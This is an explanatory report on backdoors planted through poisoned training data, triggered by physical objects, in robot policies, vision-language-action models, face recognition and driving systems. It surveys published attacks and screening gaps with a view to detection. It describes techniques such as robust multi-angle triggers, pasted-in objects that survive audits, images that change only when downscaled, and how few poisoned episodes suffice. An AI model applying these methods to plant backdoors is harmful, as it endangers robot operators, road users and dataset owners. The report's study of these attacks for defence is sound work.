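# Detecting backdoors triggered by physical objects in the training data of robots

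## What is a backdoor, and how can one enter a robot's training data?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. In robotics, the trigger can be a physical object. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two commercial robot arms sort gray screws into a left-hand container and black screws into a right-hand one. Without the trigger, one arm succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and the other in all 10. When the trigger, a common workshop object, lay at the bottom of the workspace in view of the overhead camera, the arms picked up the black screw but dropped it while lifting it. This happened in 9 of 10 runs on one arm and all 10 on the other. The behaviour came from five tampered recordings, which made up a tenth of the training set.

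Dropping a screw is an ordinary motion for a robot arm. It exceeds no limit on joint position, torque or force, so conventional safety monitoring can miss it, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If an attacker used the training data to plant a backdoor that causes this motion, those data are the earliest place to catch it.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

A robot's policy is the trained model that turns camera images and the robot's own state into movements. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a widely used open-source library, describes the usual way to build a policy from human examples, which is imitation learning by behavioural cloning. People perform the task with the robot, and a model learns p(a|s), the probability of each action *a* in the state *s* measured by the sensors. Each recorded performance is called a demonstration, or episode. An operator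 usually steers the robot by teleoperation, either moving a second "leader" arm that the robot copies or holding virtual-reality controllers, while a computer logs images, joint positions and actions.

The policy learns that a screw's colour matters only from the recorded demonstrations. Training strengthens its reliance on whatever in the input predicts the recorded actions. If an object is visible in a handful of demonstrations, and the arm drops the screw in exactly those demonstrations, the object predicts the drop very well. The policy can learn that link and still keep what it learned from the other recordings, which is why a backdoored robot can pass its ordinary tests.

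Many newer policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers start with a model that already connects pictures with text and train it further on demonstrations, so that it produces robot actions from images and a written instruction. The output is typically an action chunk, a short sequence of commands for the robot to carry out. *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA model in which one chunk covers a second of motion.

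Fang and colleagues count LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with written instructions, among the field's mainstream simulation benchmarks. Security researchers like it too, because simulations are easy to run and repeat. But LIBERO's objects and lighting are rendered, so a result with a simulated mug is weaker evidence about a mug on a real table.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

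A rollout is one run of a trained policy on a task. The clean success rate is the share of rollouts without the trigger in which the policy completes its task. The poisoning rate is the share of training demonstrations that the attacker altered or added (10% for the screws).

The attack success rate, the share of triggered tests that end the way the attacker wanted, is less consistent because researchers disagree about what to count. Zhang and colleagues count rollouts in which the arm performs the attacker's chosen act. *BadVLA* (2025), an early attack study on VLA models, counts "harmful or erroneous actions", which include mere fumbling. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, therefore classes the BadVLA attack as untargeted. Other researchers report only how far task success falls. The same 95% rate in two papers may thus describe quite different degrees of control over the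 robot.

Two rates measure how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of poisoned demonstrations (or triggered rollouts) that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean ones that it flags. The false-alarm rate matters more than it may seem to, because poisoned episodes are rare. In a dataset of 320 clean episodes and 3 poisoned ones, a detector that finds all three but has a false-alarm rate of 5% also flags 16 clean episodes. Across 50,000 episodes, the same rate leaves about 2,500 clean recordings for someone to review.

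### Three kinds of attacker

What a defender can find depends on what the attacker controlled.

A data contributor can add or alter demonstrations in a dataset but cannot control what happens afterwards. Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of attacker by mixing poisoned episodes with clean ones and then training the policy in the normal way.

*BadVLA* assumes that the adversary is a training provider. In this "Training-as-a-Service" setting, a customer without enough computing power has an outside firm train the model and sees little of the process. The adversary knows the model's architecture and pretrained weights, and can change the data, the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and the optimisation procedure, but cannot change the architecture or control the later deployment.

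An attacker can also tamper with a model's weights after training. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, includes an attack that flips bits in the stored weights and needs no poisoned data.

Only a data contributor must leave poisoned demonstrations in the dataset, because this attacker can influence the policy only through demonstrations. Any link the policy learns between the object and the action must therefore be in those files. A training provider may also use poisoned samples but can keep them on its own computers, so a customer who audits the dataset they originally sent will find nothing wrong. An attacker who tampers with the policy's weights leaves no trace in any dataset. Even a perfect audit of the demonstrations can therefore rule out only tampering by a data contributor.

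An organization's place in the supply chain affects whether it can search for the poisoned data. Suppose a contributor poisons a public dataset, a laboratory trains a general model on it, and a factory downloads that model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own clean demonstrations. The laboratory has the poisoned files and could in principle find them, but the factory has only the model's weights. Fang and colleagues complain that most frontier VLA models are closed and that the few exceptions are released as weights without the training data, so the factory often could not audit that data. A factory that uses *SmolVLA* (2025), a small open VLA model, is in a better position because the developers list the community datasets they used.

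### Where the demonstrations come from

Each robot demonstration takes a person's time to record, and developers get them wherever they can. In one of the more orderly efforts, *DROID*, 50 data collectors at 13 institutions recorded 564 scenes over 12 months, all with the same model of arm, cameras and headset. Companies also employ operators directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day having a robot pour the same cup of coffee.

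Crowdsourcing lets many more people contribute training data. Shao (2026) reports in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* that the startup Memories.ai pays gig workers to film themselves doing tasks such as preparing food and stocking shelves. The company says its network recorded over a million hours in the first month of testing. These videos contain no robot actions, and developers still have to work out how to translate a hand's movements into a robot arm's, so poisoning a video is a less direct way to tamper with a policy than poisoning a demonstration. Still, the person filming has considerable control over which objects are in the room.

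Robot training data also comes from community uploads. The cheapest arm that the LeRobot library supports costs about €225, and a single command records a set of episodes and uploads them to Hugging Face, which hosts the library's datasets. Cadene and colleagues counted more than 16,000 openly shared datasets from over 2,200 contributors by September 2025.

Other people then pool this material and train on it. The SmolVLA developers used 481 community datasets. Fang and colleagues used 1,222 datasets from 377 users, containing 38,059 episodes. Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* packages another 791, with 50,622 episodes from 235 contributors. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) merges parts of six larger dataset families, some of them simulated, into about 10,200 hours of data in one format. A developer who fine-tunes on any of these pools relies on data from hundreds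 of strangers, mostly without knowing it.

### What the collections check

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every uploaded file for malware each time a contributor saves a change. This helps against malicious code, but a poisoned demonstration contains no code, only a working video and a working table of joint positions. Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, the current documentation of the format, likewise deals with the files, specifically whether they load.

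Companies that publish data together with the LeRobot team do get a human review. According to Hugging Face's August 2026 guide, *Releasing physical AI data & models*, the review covers the repository structure, the dataset format, the descriptive cards and the metadata. The guide also advises publishers to play a few real episodes in the viewer before the announcement. Laboratories that want to join *Open X-Embodiment*, a large pool of robot datasets, fill in an enrolment form with the origin of the data and some metadata. Open X-Embodiment accepts only datasets under a permissive licence, and relies on the contributor's own statement that the institution has given permission and that the data complies with the law.

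People who assemble training sets filter more strictly, mostly for quality. Hugging Face reduced its pooled collection from 851 datasets to 791; the removals it describes were for missing video files and data types that crashed training. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* applies four quality checks and marks the data that pass as valid. *GreenWAM* (2026), another model trained on pooled public data, drops idle, duplicated, cut and undecodable clips, reducing its corpus from 1.44 million clips to 1.43 million.

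Fang and colleagues filter their community data in four stages. They check that the files are structurally sound, remove datasets that look like evaluation runs, check licences, and apply an automatic quality score, with a threshold taken from datasets that humans had audited. Only the last stage measures how well the robot performs, and it scores three episodes per dataset. Since the datasets they kept average about 31 episodes, roughly nine in ten episodes go unscored. This is a sensible way to weed out careless contributors, but it offers much less protection against someone who tampers with a few episodes in an otherwise good dataset.

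*AIRoA MoMa* (2026), a large dataset from a fleet of robots, comes closer to screening for backdoors. Its automated checks cover dropped frames, trembling motion, and mismatches between the written instruction and the recorded movement. If a demonstration is labelled as putting the black screw in the right-hand container but the arm drops the screw, that is a mismatch whether the operator was clumsy or malicious. Such a check could therefore catch some poisoned episodes by accident, but it would miss those where the planted behaviour fits the instruction. None of the checks described here compares what the arm does when a particular object is in view with what it does when the object is absent, a comparison that would reveal an object-triggered backdoor.

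### Three poisoned episodes

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tried to find how little tampering it takes to plant a backdoor in a real robot. They fine-tuned SmolVLA on 320 clean episodes to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square. They then trained three versions, with zero, one and three poisoned episodes. Each poisoned episode paired a made-up command word, "!Imperio", with one fixed arm position. Because the trigger was a word in the written instruction, the study is not evidence that three episodes would be enough for a trigger that is a physical object.

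With three poisoned episodes, just under 1% of the training set, the robot completed the task in 0 of 90 rollouts when the instruction contained the trigger word. Without the word it succeeded about half the time, the same as the unpoisoned version. The 50% rate reflects a hard task and a 30-second limit. Bühler and Schutera also compared the model's predicted joint angles with those in 80 held-out recordings, on a scale where 1 is the best result in the experiment and 0 the worst. The score fell from about 0.94 to 0.17 when the word was present, so the model had learned to output the planted position instead of the movements for the task. The poisoned episodes always had the word at the front of the instruction, but the trigger worked just as well in the middle or at the end.

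The result for a single poisoned episode is harder to interpret. Success with the word fell from 50% to 6.7%, but the unpoisoned model also succeeded only 27.8% of the time with the word, presumably because a strange token in the instruction confuses it. About half of the drop therefore occurred without any poison. The predicted joint angles also stayed near 0.94, which fits a robot that moves plausibly and misses, rather than one obeying a planted command. Bühler and Schutera trained one model per condition, so some of the remaining gap could be chance variation between training runs. The three-episode result is much stronger evidence of a backdoor, because the model produced the attacker's specific output.

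Nobody knows whether so few episodes would work in a large pool. Bühler and Schutera extrapolate their 1% to the 22,900 episodes of the SmolVLA community data and get about 230 poisoned episodes, close to the average of about 215 that each contributor supplied to Hugging Face's later pool. The number needed could be even lower. Bühler and Schutera cite work by Souly and colleagues in which some 250 poisoned samples were enough for language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so the number hardly grew with scale. Nobody has shown the same for robots, and Bühler and Schutera leave the question open while urging developers to keep track of where their data come from.

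A trigger word, though, is easier for an auditor to find than a trigger object. The LeRobot format keeps a dataset's task descriptions together in one file, so a person can read through the list and notice "!Imperio". Pooling might even remove the word, since both the SmolVLA developers and Fang and colleagues had a vision-language model write new instructions for community data. The list of task descriptions doesn't show which objects were on the table. A trigger object is a patch of pixels in some of the 26 million frames of a pool like Hugging Face's, among whatever else was on the contributors' tables, and rewriting the instructions doesn't remove it.

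## Can an ordinary object act as a trigger for a vision model?

For an object to work as a trigger, a network has to learn to associate it with the attacker's chosen output, even though the object looks different from image to image. A mug beside the gripper and a mug at the far edge of the table produce very different pixels. Years before the robot experiments described above, researchers tested whether networks can learn such associations, using models that recognise road signs and faces.

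### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained detectors on a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They pasted a small picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop signs and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. The resulting networks misread 90% to 94% of stop signs that carried the trigger. They read signs without the trigger about as accurately as a clean network did.

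The team then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was the only physical test, and it used one sign and one sticker without varying the distance, angle or light. The stickers pasted into the images were also simpler than real ones, because the dataset didn't record each sign's angle and so the team couldn't tilt the stickers to match. A Post-it is flat and sits on the object the network is classifying, whereas a mug on a workbench has a different outline from every side and usually stands next to whatever the robot is handling.

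A factory that fine-tunes a downloaded model may inherit its backdoor. Gu and colleagues kept the early layers of a backdoored network, which pick out visual features, and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish signs. The trigger stickers lowered the new network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. They lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2% in a network that came from a clean one. Retraining made the backdoor much weaker but did not remove it.

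### What changes when the trigger is real

A digital trigger is a pattern edited into the image file, so the network can receive identical pixel values in the same place every time. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, measured how much a backdoor depends on this consistency. They planted one in image classifiers using a black and grey square, three pixels wide, in the corner of the picture. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate (here, the share of images that the network put in the attacker's class) from 100% to below 50%. Mirroring the whole image cut it to about 1%. The backdoor also failed when they printed some of the triggered images and photographed them from near and far. A second version, trained with the square in varying positions and sizes, worked on all the printed images they tried.

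A real object's appearance in an image changes with viewpoint, distance, lighting and whatever is in front of it. *Detector Collapse* (2024), a study of object detectors, tested a physical trigger filmed at angles from 15 to 165 degrees and distances from one to five metres. A fixed pattern became much less reliable as angle and distance changed. Training the detector on the general features of a basketball and then using a real ball as the trigger worked better.

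The network has to learn to recognize the object rather than one picture of it, so the training images must show the object in different ways. For a photo dataset, someone has to create that variety deliberately. But a robot demonstration is a video, and if the camera is on the robot's wrist, a single episode already shows the object from many distances and angles.

Unlike a digital trigger such as a three-pixel grey square, a physical trigger such as a mug can also appear in a kitchen by chance. This is a problem for the attacker, because the backdoor may activate unintentionally and alert the model's owner. It makes the auditor's job harder too, because a mug in a training image is no reason for suspicion.

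### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a much larger test with real objects. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, 535 of them without a trigger. The others showed volunteers wearing seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They assumed the attacker was a data contributor who adds mislabelled photographs.

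Wenger and colleagues then adapted three standard face-recognition networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet) to recognise the ten volunteers. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training photographs showed the trigger, and these were all labelled with one target person's name. The attack success rate was the share of new photographs showing the trigger that the network identified as the target. They used each volunteer as the target in turn and averaged the results. A clean network scored about 10%, as expected with ten people.

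Six of the seven objects worked as triggers. Of the 18 combinations of these objects with the three networks, 17 had success rates between 94% and 100%, and the exception was white tape on DenseNet, at 81%. Earrings did worse, with 58% on ResNet50, 69% on VGG16 and 85% on DenseNet. The 85% is probably an overestimate, because that network's accuracy on clean photographs had dropped to 63%. Wenger and colleagues found that networks trained on the earring photographs tended to identify people without earrings as the target, so the earrings may have contributed little to some of the successes.

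A poisoning rate of 25% is high, although in a dataset this small it is only about 140 photographs. To simulate a weaker attacker, Wenger and colleagues mixed their ten volunteers with 65 public figures from another dataset and put the trigger in only a quarter of the volunteers' photographs. Sunglasses still worked 100% of the time, the bandana 98% and the tattoos 97% and 99%, but the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. With up to 500 people in the dataset, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

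**Location and content.** The earrings must have failed because of their location, since moving the same objects changed the success rate. When Wenger and colleagues used image editing to move the earrings to the middle of the face, success on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the other objects down to the neck, success fell from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. Size is an unlikely reason for the earrings' failure, since the tattoos were about as small and worked better. Maps of the image regions that the networks relied on also support location as the explanation, because even a network trained on the earring photographs relied mainly on facial features.

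With DenseNet, the attack using sunglasses at the neck still succeeded 100% of the time, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 98% to 82%. A badly placed trigger can thus lower a model's accuracy on clean photographs enough that a developer might well notice.

An object at the edge of a robot's view can still act as a trigger. In the screw-sorting experiment, the trigger worked from the bottom edge of the workspace. Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of networks that had been trained to tell faces apart. Those networks had probably learned to ignore whatever lay outside the face, but a robot policy has to attend to its whole workspace.

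**Pasted-in objects.** Wenger and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with the sunglasses or bandana digitally pasted in, then tested them on people wearing the real objects. At poisoning rates of up to 40%, the real objects activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted ones. An attacker therefore doesn't need to photograph people wearing the object, so an auditor can't assume that a poisoned image is an authentic photograph. The backdoors also worked under ordinary camera conditions. In stills from a phone video, shot in surroundings the network had never seen, the bandana activated the backdoor 95% of the time.

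Objects other than the intended triggers also activated the backdoors. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 everyday accessories, such as hats, scarves and headbands. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, which trained the network not to treat glasses alone as a trigger. After the team removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. The range of objects that activate a backdoor therefore depends partly on the clean data, which a contributor may not control.

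Most of this concerns faces. A smaller test used nine kinds of household object, coffee mugs among them, with a smiley sticker as the trigger, and success passed 90% once a tenth of the training images were poisoned. (The four existing defences that Wenger and colleagues tried mostly missed the face backdoors.)

### Objects beside the road

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked software that finds lane markings in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. A single traffic cone would be a poor trigger because cones are common on roads, so the team used two cones close together, one upright and one fallen, in a set position on the adjacent lane. They found no such pattern in common traffic datasets. They assumed an attacker who works as a data vendor or annotation service and adds a few samples without knowing which algorithm the customer will use. With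 less than 3% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time on a public dataset. The team also tested the attack on two unmanned vehicles, and one running a backdoored model drove across the lane and into a roadside bush.

Han and colleagues also showed that a poisoned image can look clean and correctly labelled at full size and change only when the training software shrinks it. Anyone checking images by eye should therefore view them at the size the network receives.

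*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who supplies the finished model. The researchers planted backdoors in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which take an image of a street scene and recommend a driving action in words. The trigger was a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose or a fire hydrant, and the planted recommendation was to brake suddenly or to accelerate suddenly. For training, the researchers used an image-editing model to add the objects to 3,000 street images. On 1,000 other images edited in the same way, the attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of cases with LLaVA-1.5 and in 57% to 79% with MiniGPT-4, depending on the object and the action.

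Ni and colleagues then tested LLaVA-1.5 on real photographs. In 100 pictures of people holding a red balloon, it recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time, slightly more often than with edited balloons. This supports the finding of Wenger and colleagues that pasted-in objects can replace real ones during training. The other real-world tests, with the cone and the football, used only 25 photographs each, and none of the tests involved driving a car.

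This backdoor was also less well hidden than one would expect from its benchmark scores. The tampered models did almost as well as the clean one on two standard question-answering tests, but the balloon version of LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration on 1.1% of ordinary street images with no added balloon. A developer who tested the model on driving would have a fair chance of noticing this.

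Later results on lane detection are weaker than the 96% that Han and colleagues reported. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that earlier attacks lost much of their effect when the viewpoint, weather or lighting changed, and used shapeless spots of mud as a trigger instead. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reran a version of the cone attack at a 10% poisoning rate. The attack averaged about 90% or more on highway images for three of four networks, but only 63% to 69% on crowded city streets.

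Liao and colleagues also took real cones to four closed roads. They had poisoned the training data with edited images so that the cones would make the network shift every detected lane to one side. The attack success rate was 57% in 100 photographs taken by day and by night, and it dropped to between 45% and 49% when they added artificial rain, blur or occlusion. The same attack on the same network had reached 74% with edited images, but those images contained mud instead of cones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of going from edited images to real ones. A 57% success rate would still be enough for an attacker who needs a car to leave its lane only once.

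When the team asked a vision-language model to look for anomalies in poisoned images from the training data, it flagged only 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

### From one object to a combination

Later work has made object triggers less sensitive to position. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) photographed a mug from many angles and pasted it into training images at various sizes and positions. They compared it with a fixed patch that always appeared in the same corner during training. Both triggers succeeded about 94% of the time in that corner. Averaged over positions across the whole image, the mug succeeded 91% of the time and the patch 21%.

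This is good evidence that a detector can learn a mug as an object, but weaker evidence about what a data contributor could do. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls training, and they poisoned 30% of the images for some attacks and 70% for others. They also pasted the mug into the test images rather than filming it in a scene.

Other recent triggers involve more than a single object. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger for an object detector is the spatial relation between objects, with reported success rates above 95%. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a simulated self-driving car misbehaves when nearby vehicles follow particular paths. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the backdoor needs both graffiti in the scene and a mixed-language cue in the written text, so testing the model with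 the right graffiti and an ordinary instruction would not reveal it.

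## What have poisoned demonstrations made robots do?

A robot arm takes hundreds of small actions to complete a task, and each one changes what its camera sees next. An attacker who wants the arm to do something specific therefore has to control it over many steps, whereas an attack on a lane detector can succeed with a single error, such as mistaking two cones for a bend. Attacks on robots differ mostly in how well they sustain this control.

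Failure is the easiest behavior to cause with poisoned demonstrations. In *BadVLA*, the robot fails at its task when a red mug is in view. Forcing a particular action is harder. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *TabVLA*) made a gripper open and drop whatever it was holding. Zhang and colleagues also forced a particular action, making robot arms drop screws.

It is hardest to make the robot carry out a different task from start to finish. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao et al., 2025) did this with an attack called GoBA, and *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) did it with one called BackdoorVLA. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha et al., 2025) did the same to software agents that plan household chores.

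The table lists the main results with an object as the only trigger. Each team defined attack success in its own way.

| Study | Attacker | Trigger object | Share poisoned | Tested on | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Training provider | Red mug | n/a | OpenVLA, simulation | 98% | 95–100% |
| Xu and colleagues | Data contributor | Blue cube | 4% | π0-fast, real arm | 20% | Not reported |
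| Zhang and colleagues | Data contributor | Workshop objects | 10% | Two real arms | 36 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Data contributor | Box with a warning label | 10% | π0 / OpenVLA, simulation | 97% / 58% | 95% / 80% |
| Li and colleagues | Data contributor | Popcorn container | 4% | Three VLA models, simulation | 46% | 76% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Publisher of a fine-tuned model | Knife or vase | n/a | Two planning models, simulation | 59–81% | 18–34% |

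### Making the task fail

Most of the experiments in *BadVLA* used OpenVLA, an open VLA model, on LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks each. With the red mug in view, the backdoored policies completed no tasks in three suites and 5% in the fourth, compared with 95% to 100% without it. An untampered policy completed 93% to 97% with the mug in view, so the mug alone did not cause the failures.

The attack success rate of 98% comes from a formula that combines both halves of this result:

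attack success rate = (1 − *B*₁ / *U*₁) × (*B*₀ / *U*₀), capped at 100%

Here *B* is the backdoored policy's task success rate and *U* is an untampered policy's. The subscript is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. For the suite where the backdoored policy still completed 5% of its tasks, the formula gives (1 − 5/95) × (100/98.3), or 96.4%. The first factor is high when the robot fails with the trigger present, and the second falls if the robot does worse without the trigger. Neither factor depends on what the robot does instead of its task. The arm starts out normally, then drifts further and further from its path until it misses the object. An operator could easily mistake this for ordinary unreliability.

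Li and colleagues repeated the attack on three VLA models, again with a red mug, and counted every failed task as a success for the attacker. By this count, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time on each model. They warn that the count can't separate the attack's effect from the model's own failures. On LIBERO's suite of long tasks, for example, the versions of one model (SpatialVLA) that they had poisoned for a different attack completed only 14% to 23% of tasks when no trigger was present, so the same count would give an attacker a success rate of about 80% without any trigger.

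### Forcing one action

Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker is a data contributor. In simulation, their trigger was a red circle drawn into the corner of the camera image once the robot had lifted an object. They counted the attack as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 simulated seconds. They excluded rollouts in which the robot never lifted anything, so that failures to lift would not be mistaken for effects of the backdoor.

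The gripper opened in 98.7% to 99.8% of the remaining rollouts, whether 5% of the 432 training episodes were poisoned or only 0.31%, which is one or two episodes. Without the circle, the policies kept about 99% of an unpoisoned policy's task success.

The red circle is a digital trigger that always appeared in the same place during training. When Xu and colleagues moved it to the centre of the image at test time, the attack's success rate fell to 0.5%. Changing it to a triangle, doubling its size or making it mostly transparent had no effect, so the policy had apparently learned where the mark was more than what it looked like. One or two episodes may therefore not be enough to turn a physical object such as a mug into a trigger. If they were, screening a large dataset would be close to hopeless.

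The one test with a real object went much worse for the attacker. Xu and colleagues used a small blue cube as the trigger for a real Franka arm running π0-fast, another VLA model, and poisoned 4% of the episodes. The attack worked in 20% of 200 trials. The cube stayed still on the table, but its position in the image shifted as the robot and the camera's viewpoint moved, and Xu and colleagues blame this for the drop. That fits the result with the displaced circle, although the model and the robot also changed between the two experiments. (Li and colleagues report the same 20% over 200 trials on the same type of arm. The two papers share most of their authors, so this is probably the same experiment and not a replication.)

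Zhang and colleagues had far more success with real objects. Their two arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, sorted screws and, in a second task, collected items from a table and placed them on a tray by colour. In the second task, the trigger was in the upper right corner of the overhead camera's view, and the planted behaviour was to drop a roll of blue solder wire while lifting it. With the trigger present, the FANUC arm dropped the roll in 9 of 10 runs and the xArm in 8 of 10. Without the trigger, the FANUC arm completed all 10 runs and the xArm completed 9 of 10. Over both tasks and both arms, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs with the trigger, and the robots did their normal work in 37 of 40 runs without it.

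Ten runs is a small sample, so 8 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Pooling the runs narrows that range to roughly 76% to 97%, and the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke because it appeared on two arms and two tasks.

The overhead camera probably helps explain why these objects worked 90% of the time and the blue cube only 20%, since a stationary object stays in the same place in the image. Zhang and colleagues also poisoned a larger share of the data (10%) and trained a visuomotor policy, which maps camera images directly to movements, on only about 50 episodes. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

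### Making the robot pursue another goal

The attacker in GoBA is also a data contributor. Zhou and colleagues had people record the poisoned demonstrations in the LIBERO simulator with a hand controller, as LIBERO's developers had done. The written instruction stayed the same, for example to put the alphabet soup in the basket, but the scene also contained a box with a toxic-material label. The arm picked up that box and put it on the right side of the table.

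Zhou and colleagues sorted the triggered rollouts by whether the robot ignored everything, touched or lifted the box without finishing, or put the box where the attacker wanted it. With 10% of the data poisoned, π0 finished the attacker's task in 97% of rollouts on average and OpenVLA in 58%. In most of OpenVLA's other rollouts, the arm reached for the box but mishandled it. Both models did their ordinary tasks about as well as unpoisoned versions.

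The success rate in this experiment depends heavily on how success is defined. When Zhou and colleagues scored the same OpenVLA policies, with the same trigger, using the formula from *BadVLA*, the rate was 99.6% instead of 58%, because that formula gives full credit for a robot that grabs the box and drops it.

The robot's abilities also limit this kind of attack. When Zhou and colleagues used a knife as the trigger, the arm picked it up and placed it correctly in only 26% of rollouts and tried and failed in 59%, because the knife was hard to grasp. In a test where the planted behaviour was to move the usual object to the wrong place, a packet of cookies worked about as well as a trigger when shrunk to a thousandth of its normal volume, or a tenth of its length in each direction. A trigger can therefore be small enough for a reviewer to overlook. With one exception, a policy trained on a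 packet of one size did not respond properly to a packet of another size, so someone who tests a suspect policy with a slightly different object could wrongly conclude that it is clean.

Li and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting their attack, BackdoorVLA, as successful only if the robot carries out a whole action sequence chosen in advance. The main version requires both a popcorn container in the scene and the made-up phrase "\*magic\*" in the instruction. With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, it succeeded in 58% of triggered rollouts, averaged over three VLA models. With the container as the only trigger, the average was 46%, but results varied widely. OpenVLA carried out the planted sequence 99% of the time in the suite about handling different objects and 5% in the suite about different goals.

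The phrase alone did better than either version, at 67%. Xu and colleagues found the reverse at low poisoning rates, where their visual trigger, a red circle, was more reliable, so neither kind of trigger is always stronger. Li and colleagues also found that attack success rose and then fell as training went on, and they picked a training length for each model that suited the attack. A real data contributor could not do that, so the published rates are probably higher than a real attack would achieve.

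In a test on a real Franka arm, BackdoorVLA's trigger combined a blue cube with the phrase. The robot was supposed to move a blue cup, but in 50% of trials it moved a piece of fried chicken instead. Its clean success rate was 60%. Because the cube always appeared with the phrase, the 50% result doesn't show what the cube could do alone.

In *BEAT*, a vision-language model looks at a simulated home and chooses each action from a fixed list, and the simulator carries out the movements. The attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it for download as a useful model. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* lists BEAT under data poisoning, but the attack as described requires more than contributing data. In one simulator, seeing a kitchen knife made the agent pick it up and put it on the sofa. In the other, seeing a vase made the agent pick it up and drop it on the floor.

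Zhan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the knife or vase ended up where the attacker wanted it. This happened in 59% to 81% of tests, depending on the model and simulator, and the planted plans took nine steps on average. The agents completed only 18% to 34% of their ordinary chores, but this would not reveal the backdoor, because models fine-tuned on clean data alone did slightly worse. Attacks probably succeeded more often than ordinary chores because every attack in a given simulator calls for the same chore. The knife also activated the backdoor 92% of the time in bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets, where no training example had shown it.

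### How much poison does it take?

Neither *BadVLA* nor BEAT relies on poisoned data alone, and both papers report that just adding poisoned examples works badly. As a baseline, *BadVLA* mixed examples that paired a trigger with random actions into the clean data. The policies trained on this mixture completed 0% of their tasks in every suite, even without the trigger, so nobody would deploy them.

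This is weak evidence that data contributors are harmless. Random actions give a model nothing consistent to learn, and a score of exactly zero on clean tasks suggests that something went wrong with the training as a whole. GoBA and the industrial-arm attack both succeeded by poisoning only the data, with ordinary training and little or no loss of performance on clean tasks.

The equivalent test by Zhan and colleagues is more informative. When they fine-tuned models on a plain mixture of clean and poisoned examples, the attack still succeeded in 32% to 69% of tests. But the agents completed only 10% to 23% of their normal chores, and they started the planted behaviour in 7% to 81% of tests that contained no trigger. A user would probably notice an agent that often acted as if a knife were present when there was none. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, control over training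 made the attack more than five times as successful, so the plain mixture must have succeeded less than 20% of the time.

When Zhou and colleagues tested GoBA, the robot finished the attacker's task in 85% of rollouts with 10% of the demonstrations poisoned, 67% with 2% poisoned and 23% with 1% poisoned. Each LIBERO suite has ten tasks with 50 demonstrations each, so 2% is about one poisoned demonstration per task. At 1%, only half of the tasks had a poisoned demonstration, and only those tasks could be hijacked, so the attack's success rate on them must have been around 46%. The drop from 67% to 23% therefore came at least as much from poisoning fewer tasks as from a weaker backdoor in each.

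Adding more poisoned demonstrations doesn't always make an attack much more successful. When Li and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the training data from 2% to 4% for the two-cue version of BackdoorVLA, the attack's average success rate on OpenVLA rose from 61% to 75%. At 10%, it was 76%.

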